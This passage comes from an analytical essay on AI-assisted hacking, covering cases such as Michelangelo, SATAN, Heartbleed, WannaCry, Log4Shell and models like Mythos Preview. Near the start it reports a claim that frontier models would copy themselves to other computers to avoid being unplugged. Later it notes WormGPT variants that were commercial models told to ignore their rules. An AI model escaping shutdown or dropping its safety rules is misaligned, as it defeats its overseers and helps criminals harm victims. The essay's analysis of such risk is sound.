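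Johnson found that former officials had a wider concern about the lack of federal oversight and truly independent review. The companies ran the tests, caused the incidents and in most cases wrote the reports. In the November 2025 case, critics could at least hope that a victim or another security firm would publish its own account. In these incidents, the company that could give the fullest account was also at fault.

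The incidents also contributed to much larger claims. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, told CBS News that people couldn't "unplug" frontier models once they were in use, because the models would copy themselves to thousands of other computers. Breaking into a company's server is a much smaller feat. Tait's objection that such models need specialised supercomputers applies to Coxon's claim, but not to the risk of another break-in.

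### What one case can establish

One well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that something can't happen. After the autumn of 2026, nobody could reasonably maintain that AI can't help a criminal build a zero-day exploit, or that models lose their skill outside the laboratory.

One case doesn't reveal how common something is, because that depends on how many cases go unnoticed:

actual cases = reported cases ÷ share that someone detects and reports

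Google's single case of criminals using AI to build a zero-day would imply about five such cases if investigators catch and publish one in five, or about 500 if they catch and publish one in 500. Nobody knows the share, and it probably changes as criminals learn to hide the signs. The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic wrote that its September report covered the most notable and novel misuse it had found, not typical cases.

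A case also can't show that a new model was necessary. Testing this for PHP2Shell would mean giving the bug that researchers found in 2024 to someone as skilled as Calif's researchers, with the same amount of time and either an older model or none. Nobody published a working exploit between 2024 and 2026 without GPT-5.6 Sol, but it isn't clear that anyone that skilled had spent months trying.

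## How earlier warnings turned out

Others before Whittaker also expected mass hacking that didn't happen. Security professionals and journalists have forecast digital disasters for more than 30 years, and several of the best-known forecasts now look badly wrong. But some of the most damaging attacks in that time followed warnings that got little public attention, or came with no warning at all.

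### Two dates on the calendar

In early 1992 newspapers warned about Michelangelo, a virus that spread on infected disks and would destroy a computer's data on 6 March, the artist's birthday. John McAfee, who ran an antivirus company, said in February that it might hit five million computers. By 2 March his estimate seems to have been one million, and a few days later it was "anywhere from 50,000 to five million", according to Vice's *How the Michelangelo Virus Infected Us*.

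McAfee later estimated that the virus had struck about 10,000 computers. According to Smith's *The Little Virus That Didn't*, this was also a guess. McAfee counted calls from victims and assumed that they were 5% of the total, which implies about 500 calls. Reporters who looked for cases counted a few thousand, including 2,400 at a college where only 400 computers had any virus.

The larger number came from a study that found the virus on 15% of computers at 600 sites. The United States had about 35 million computers, and 15% of that is a little over five million, so McAfee may have assumed the same infection rate nationwide. A better forecast came from Charles Rutstein, a researcher at a security consultancy, who says he told reporters at the time to expect no more than 10,000 infected computers worldwide.

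McAfee said the press deserved a medal for preventing the damage. For press coverage to explain the gap between five million and 10,000, owners would have had to remove the virus from 499 of every 500 infected computers within a few weeks. The warnings surely helped some people, but far fewer than that.

In 2009, warnings about Conficker, a worm (a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself), focused on 1 April. The worm used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed in October 2008, but an estimated 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. It joined infected computers into a botnet, a network that one person can control remotely. Every day, these computers checked for new instructions at web addresses that the worm generated by formula. The first version generated 250 addresses a day, and the newest would generate 50,000 a day from 1 April.

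CNN said the Conficker worm would be "damaging millions of computers on April Fool's Day" (quoted that afternoon in Worthen 2009, *Conficker Scare*). Nothing happened that day, but a week later the worm's author used it to install a spam-sending program and fake antivirus software that tricked people into paying.

A coalition of companies and researchers, the Conficker Working Group, had persuaded the administrators of internet addresses in most of the countries involved to block the addresses on the worm's list. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US government based on interviews with 15 members, credits the coalition with keeping the worm's author from controlling the botnet. That explains the quiet on 1 April better than it explains the weeks that followed, because the April update travelled directly between infected computers, which blocking addresses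 could not prevent. The worm's author could apparently have sent those computers something much worse and chose not to, perhaps because so many people were watching.

Most experts, including everyone Mills interviewed for *Conficker Postmortem*, had expected a fairly quiet day. "You need something with a name and a date to make the news," Schneier told her. Researchers had been right about the worm itself, which was still on somewhere between five and 13 million computers a year after its release.

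### A scanner for everyone

The earlier case most like the launch of an AI model is SATAN, a program that searched any computer on the internet for known security holes. Conficker and Michelangelo, by contrast, were attacks already under way. Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema, who wrote SATAN, planned to give it away in April 1995. Mike Higgins, who ran the US Defense Department's computer security team, asked them to limit it to a small group of responsible people, and they refused. He compared the release to "handing a gun to a 12-year-old", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer World Expects Devil of a Time With Satan Program* (1995). Farmer also expected many systems to "get hammered", but he thought nothing less would make administrators fix them.

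Donn Parker, a veteran security consultant, predicted that the internet would be "completely wrecked". A month after the release, he conceded that this hadn't happened yet. Pessimists Archive's *Before MYTHOS, SATAN* (2026) recounts the episode and compares SATAN directly with Anthropic's model.

The best figures come from CERT/CC, a team at Carnegie Mellon University that collected reports of security incidents. Its *CERT Coordination Center Statistics* list 1,334 incidents for 1993, 2,341 for 1994 and 2,412 for 1995. Growth fell from 75% in 1994 to 3% in 1995, the year of SATAN's release. One incident could involve a single site or thousands, so the count could miss an increase in damage. In July 1995 the team also reported a large rise in attacks on NFS, the file-sharing service that contained the FreeBSD flaw, and said that programs to automate them had become widespread (*CERT Summary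 CS-95:01*, 1995). It didn't mention SATAN, which looked for weaknesses in NFS.

Practitioners had ordinary explanations for the anticlimax. Five days after the release, Ley (1995) joked on the Bugtraq mailing list about "hordes of hackers armed with SATAN" and pointed out that the program needed 32 megabytes of memory, a lot at the time, and was built to find holes rather than exploit them.

Preparation is a less likely explanation for why Parker's disaster hadn't happened. Before the release, security teams did publish instructions for closing the holes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SATAN Should Deliver a Helluva Birthday* (1995). Farmer had released the program to get such holes fixed, but many were still open in late 1996, when he surveyed 1,734 prominent machines, including those of banks, newspapers and government agencies. He reported in *Conclusions and Recommendations* (1996)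 that 65% had significant security problems and that an intruder could get into 31% with almost no effort. In a randomly chosen group, the figures were 33% and 17%.

According to Farmer, such weak sites survived because most were little more than advertisements, and an intruder who got into a bank's website couldn't steal any money. He wrote that intruders had been "generally benign" so far, but he feared this would change once there was money to take.

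### Flaws with names

Since 2014 researchers have often given serious flaws a name, a logo and a website. The practice started with Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL. To check that another computer was still connected, a computer could send it a short message and state the message's length. The other computer would send the message back without checking the stated length. Someone who sent one byte and claimed to have sent 64,000 also got back whatever was next to that byte in the server's memory, which might include passwords.

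Schneier called the flaw catastrophic and rated it 11 on a scale of one to ten. The internet engineer Paul Vixie objected on a mailing list, asking how a flaw that only let attackers read memory could be worse than the worst thing anyone had imagined (Vixie, 2014).

*The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, reports that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular had been vulnerable, including at least 44 of the top 100. Two days after the announcement, 11% were still vulnerable, and nearly two months later 3% were. In traffic recorded at four sites, the researchers found no attempts to use the flaw before the announcement, but attempts began within a day of it and came from almost 700 sources.

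The known Heartbleed thefts were serious but few. Someone stole about 900 social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency in six hours (SecurityWeek's *Canadians' Tax Data Stolen in Heartbleed Breach*). Citing one anonymous source, Kennedy (2014), in *CHS Hacked via Heartbleed Vulnerability*, linked the flaw to a breach at an American hospital company that affected 4.5 million patients. Five days after the flaw was announced, Schneier (2014) wrote in *More on Heartbleed* that stealing a site's secret encryption keys seemed "much harder than we originally thought".

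Attacks left no trace on the server, so the true number of thefts is probably higher. Still, Schneier's rating of 11 fits the flaw's ease of use better than the known damage. The biggest sites limited that damage by patching quickly. Every site in the top 500 that the researchers had found vulnerable was patched within 48 hours. Heartbleed had been in released software for two years when a Google employee found it on 21 March 2014, and a Finnish company found it independently only 12 days later.

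Two years later, Badlock also had a logo but proved less serious than its publicity suggested. The German consultancy SerNet announced a serious flaw in Windows file sharing and in Samba, a free equivalent, and said details would follow in three weeks. When they came, Microsoft rated its part "Important", its second-highest rating, and neither company knew of any attacks, according to Threatpost's *Badlock Vulnerability Falls Flat Against Its Hype* (2016). SerNet had tweeted that any marketing boost was a bonus, then deleted the tweets.

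Rapid7's *On Badlock for Samba (CVE-2016-2118) and Windows (CVE-2016-0128)* (2016) explains that an attacker had to be able to intercept traffic on the victim's network before using Badlock, and that someone in that position probably had better options. Red Hat's *How Badlock Was Discovered and Fixed* defended the flaw's seriousness, complaining that outside experts rarely read the code before rating a flaw's severity. Here they had scored eight related flaws separately, although one of them was in a component that most of the affected code relied on.

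In October 2022, the OpenSSL project gave a week's notice of a fix for a "critical" flaw, but rated the flaw "high" when it released the fix. OpenSSL's *CVE-2022-3786 and CVE-2022-3602* (2022) explains that the flaw let an attacker overwrite four bytes of memory, which can sometimes be enough to run code. The project reserves "critical" for flaws that are likely to let attackers run code in common situations, and it no longer thought this one qualified (SC Media's *OpenSSL Project reveals details around pair of vulnerabilities as it downgrades severity* (2022)). To exploit the flaw, an attacker generally needed a recognised authority to sign a malicious security certificate. The project knew of no working exploit or attacks, according to ITPro's *OpenSSL 3.0 vulnerability* (2022).

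The alarm over CUPS, the software that handles printing on most Linux systems, followed a similar course in September 2024. The researcher Simone Margaritelli announced on social media that a stranger could take over any Linux machine and that the flaw's severity score was 9.9 out of 10. The details, which leaked early, were less alarming. An attacker could add a fake printer to a machine whose printing service was open to the network, but nothing harmful ran until someone printed to it. Akamai counted about 198,000 machines exposed to the internet, a small share of all Linux systems, and no large attack followed.

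The last three alarms all began with a severity claim that outsiders couldn't yet check. Advance notice lets administrators clear their schedules, but the finder has to judge the danger before other experts have tested it. Anthropic was in a similar position in April 2026 because it withheld the details of nearly all its findings. OpenSSL at least had a written definition of "critical" and used it to downgrade a bug it had announced as critical.

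### Attacks that followed quieter warnings

In March 2017 Microsoft released a critical patch for a flaw in Windows file sharing, the technology that Badlock had also concerned, but this flaw had no logo or countdown. A month later an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's working exploit for it. On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, the WannaCry worm used the exploit to spread ransomware. Europol counted more than 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries.

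The worm disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital and other trusts in England's National Health Service, which had to cancel thousands of appointments. The service's technical body had sent out critical alerts in March and April telling organisations to install the patch, according to Britain's National Audit Office. The warning was accurate and early, but too few people acted on it. The researcher Marcus Hutchins limited the damage when he noticed that the worm checked for a particular web address and registered that address for about $10. The worm stopped if the address existed.

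Companies that used MOVEit, a program for sending each other large files, had no warning before the attacks began. The criminal group Cl0p began stealing from MOVEit servers on 27 May 2023, during a holiday weekend in the United States, and the program's maker announced the flaw four days later. The security company Emsisoft eventually counted more than 2,700 affected organisations and about 95 million people.

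The loud alarm over Log4Shell was justified. In December 2021 researchers disclosed that attackers could run their own code through a flaw in Log4j, a component that a huge number of programs use to keep records of events. They only had to get the program to record a certain line of text, for example by typing it into a login box. Jen Easterly, then head of CISA, called Log4Shell the most serious flaw she had seen in her career.

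Seven months later the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts, reported that attackers had used the Log4j flaw less than many experts had predicted. It knew of no significant attacks on critical infrastructure and no "high impact" incidents by state hackers, according to CBS News. But the board said this conclusion was hard to reach, because "no authoritative source exists" on exploitation and many organisations didn't collect the information (HSToday's *Cyber Safety Review Board Makes Security Hygiene, Software Ecosystem Recommendations After Log4j*). Verdict reported that a security vendor's chief trust officer found it hard to believe such a common flaw had done no real damage to infrastructure.

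The board also expected the flaw to persist for years or even decades, and one federal department had already spent 33,000 hours on it, or about a year's work for 16 people, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Four months after the board published its findings, CISA and the FBI disclosed that hackers backed by the Iranian government had used Log4Shell to break into a federal agency before those findings came out. Counts of harm made in the first few months are therefore likely to be too low, including for PHP2Shell.

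### What the damaging flaws had in common

| Flaw | What an attacker needed | Time between the fix and attacks | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows flaw used by Conficker (2008) | A connection to the machine | 29 days before the worm | Millions of computers infected |
| Heartbleed (2014) | A connection to the server | Less than a day | A few known data thefts, one probably very large |
| Badlock (2016) | A position inside the victim's network | No known attacks when the fix came out | None known |
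| Windows flaw used by WannaCry (2017) | A connection to the machine | 59 days before the worm | More than 200,000 victims |
| Log4Shell (2021) | A line of text that the program would record | Attacks came first | Many break-ins, but fewer than predicted |
| OpenSSL (2022) | Usually a malicious certificate with a valid signature | No known attacks when the fix came out | None known |
| MOVEit (2023) | A connection to the server | Attacks came first | About 2,700 organisations |
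| CUPS (2024) | An exposed printing service and a user who prints | No known large attack | None known |

Every flaw that did real damage let a stranger attack over a network without any action by the victim. The three flaws with no known harm each required something more. This difference was visible the day the details came out, which makes it more useful than a severity score or the amount of press coverage.

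The two worms depended on slow patching, since both used flaws that Microsoft had already fixed. Wide deployment matters less than people tend to assume. Only about 3,000 MOVEit servers were open to the internet, far fewer than the machines exposed to the CUPS flaw, but each held files that many organisations had shared, so a criminal who broke into one could extort all of them. Log4Shell was widespread, but attackers often had to work out separately for each product how to get their text logged and what they could do next.

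### Warnings about AI models

People were warning about AI and crime well before 2026. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write a convincing page of text, but held back the full version because it was worried about fake news, impersonation, and automated spam and phishing. It released larger versions in stages. Two graduate students published their own copy of the full model in August, and OpenAI released the original in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

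No one has documented any damage from GPT-2 itself. Chatbots that could do what OpenAI had feared reached the public about three years later, and criminals now use such models to write phishing emails. OpenAI overestimated the danger of GPT-2 but correctly predicted what later models would make easy. Sceptics of Mythos Preview would easily have seen the resemblance, especially as Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, helped build GPT-2.

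In July 2023 the email security company SlashNext warned about WormGPT, a chatbot sold on a criminal forum without the usual safety rules. It was apparently based on GPT-J, a free model from 2021 that was much weaker than ChatGPT. SlashNext asked it to write an email pressing an employee to pay a fake invoice and found the result unsettlingly persuasive. The seller closed the service within weeks, after the journalist Brian Krebs identified him. Others reused the name. In 2025 researchers at Cato Networks found versions that were just the commercial model Grok or the open model Mixtral with instructions to ignore their rules. This fits Collier's account of "dark AI" on the forums.

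In April 2024 Richard Fang, Daniel Kang and two colleagues at the University of Illinois reported that GPT-4 could exploit 13 of 15 published flaws (87%), while every other model they tried exploited none. GPT-4 had five attempts at each flaw and succeeded on about 40% of individual attempts. Without the published descriptions, it exploited only one of the 15.

Chris Rohlf, a security engineer, objected that exploits for most of these flaws were already public and that the agent could search the web, so it may have found exploits rather than worked them out itself. Many of the flaws were also simple mistakes in web applications. The researchers partly addressed the objection in their paper by noting that 11 of the flaws were newer than GPT-4's training data, but the agent could still have found exploits through web searches. They withheld their prompts at OpenAI's request, which made the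 test hard for others to repeat.

ExploitGym suggests the critics were right that the 15 flaws were easy. Mythos Preview, a far stronger model, built exploits for only 17% of ExploitGym's 898 flaws. But models were writing exploits within two years, so it was wrong to conclude from the weak design that they wouldn't soon do so.

Britain's NCSC made the most careful early forecast, writing in January 2024 that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. It expected the gains to come mostly from better reconnaissance and deception, and thought only the best-resourced attackers would be able to use AI for advanced operations before 2025.

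The NCSC dealt with 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. The rise fits the forecast, but the agency didn't show that AI caused it, and several of the worst British cases that year began with criminals tricking people, which didn't clearly require an AI model. Unlike most forecasts, this one had a deadline, but it didn't specify the size of the increase, so almost any rise would have confirmed it.

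### What a list of failed alarms can prove

Scholars made a more general case against cyber alarms in the years before WannaCry. Brito and Watkins (2011) wrote in *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* that Washington had been producing alarmist language about cyberattacks for two years. In the version published in a Harvard law journal, they compared this language to the portrayal of Iraq before the 2003 invasion and to the "bomber gap" of the 1950s, when US officials greatly overestimated the Soviet air force. They noted that an industry stood to gain from the alarm and asked for better justification for the spending.

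Sean Lawson of the University of Utah documented similar rhetoric in *Beyond Cyber Doom*, which Technology Liberation Front's *Cybersecurity Threat Inflation Watch* (2012) places in the same body of work. He also looked at real blackouts, bombing campaigns and natural disasters, and found that societies had generally recovered better than the people who imagined a cyber catastrophe assumed they would. The Mercatus Center, which published both papers, generally favours less regulation, so its scholars had their own point of view.

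*Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), agreed that the subject deserved debate but disputed Brito and Watkins's conclusions. Later events also went partly against Brito and Watkins. In June 2017 NotPetya, a destructive worm that used the same leaked exploit as WannaCry, did damage that the White House put at about $10 billion. This was not a national collapse, so it doesn't contradict Lawson, but it was much more than rhetoric.

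Their demand for evidence is still a good one, and the Five Eyes agencies' statement of June 2026 wouldn't have met it. But it is hard to satisfy because some of the best evidence is secret. For example, the NSA held an exploit capable of doing what WannaCry did, and outsiders couldn't have known this until the Shadow Brokers published it.

Any list of failed alarms, including the one above, also depends on what people remember. The security industry has given a joke award for the most overhyped bug, and the researcher David Litchfield suggested nominating Badlock within hours of its announcement, but nobody gives an award for a correct alert that everybody followed. People remember WannaCry as an attack, so few count the NHS alerts as a successful warning, and MOVEit can't appear on a list of alarms because nobody raised one. To find out how often alarms are overstated, someone would need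 to list them as they were raised, such as every emergency order CISA has issued, and check them all a few years later.

A good warning can also prevent the harm that would have proved it right, which further complicates the count. Durumeric and colleagues measured the effect of warnings after Heartbleed. They found servers that were still vulnerable three weeks after the announcement, despite the headlines, and contacted some of the operators at once and the others later. The operators contacted first were 47% more likely to patch than those not yet contacted. So warnings do work, at least when they tell a particular person about a particular machine.

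However, people who raise alarms can't automatically take credit when the harm doesn't happen. If preparation prevented the harm, those who didn't prepare should have suffered. In Farmer's survey, a third of the prominent sites were still wide open to attack 20 months after SATAN's release, yet they hadn't suffered the predicted disaster either. The hospitals that skipped Microsoft's patch in 2017 did suffer.

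Even a poor record wouldn't justify ignoring the next alarm. Suppose that one loud alarm in eight is followed by a major attack. (The number is invented, for the reasons above.) Attackers use only about 1% of all published flaws within three months, so a warning that is wrong seven times out of eight would still pick out flaws far more dangerous than average. Whether to act on it depends on the costs:

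act if chance of attack > cost of preparing ÷ loss that preparing would prevent

If preparing costs £50,000 and would prevent a £1 million loss, it is worth doing whenever the chance of that loss is above 5%. At one in eight, the company should prepare. If the record were one in 40, it shouldn't, unless it needed to do the work anyway, such as installing old patches. A history of exaggeration should therefore change the company's decision only if it brings the chance below 5%.

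### A model isn't a flaw

Nearly every one of these cases concerns a single flaw. Once the software's maker releases a fix, the number of exposed machines falls, as it did after Heartbleed. A model that finds flaws can be used on any software, including programs nobody has written yet. Its developer can restrict or withdraw it if it runs on the developer's own machines, but nobody can recall a model like Kimi K3 once people have downloaded it. Either way, a better model comes out a few months later. Warnings about a model are also harder to check, because they concern the rate of attacks in general rather than what happens to one flaw.

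Tools are a better comparison, but there are few good cases and they support different conclusions. SATAN found only known holes, didn't exploit them, and was available to everyone at once. Mythos Preview found unknown flaws, wrote exploits, and went to a selected group, as Higgins had wanted for SATAN. SATAN's harmless release is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened if Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on open sale in April.

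The Shadow Brokers' leak is closer to the release of an open-weight model, because it gave everyone something that only a very capable organisation had before. WannaCry followed 28 days later. But the leaked exploit was finished and reliable, so criminals needed little skill to use it. A model has to produce the exploit first, and the open-weight models in Hacktron's PHP2Shell test couldn't even adapt an existing one.

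A tool's effects can also take years to appear. CERT/CC's yearly count of incidents stayed below 2,600 until 1997, then reached 9,859 in 1999. In 2004 CERT/CC stopped publishing the count, explaining that automated tools had made attacks so common that it no longer meant much. The internet had also grown enormously, and SATAN was only one early tool among many, so these figures don't show that Parker was right. But anyone who judged the warnings about automated attacks by the 1995 figures would have been wrong about the next decade.
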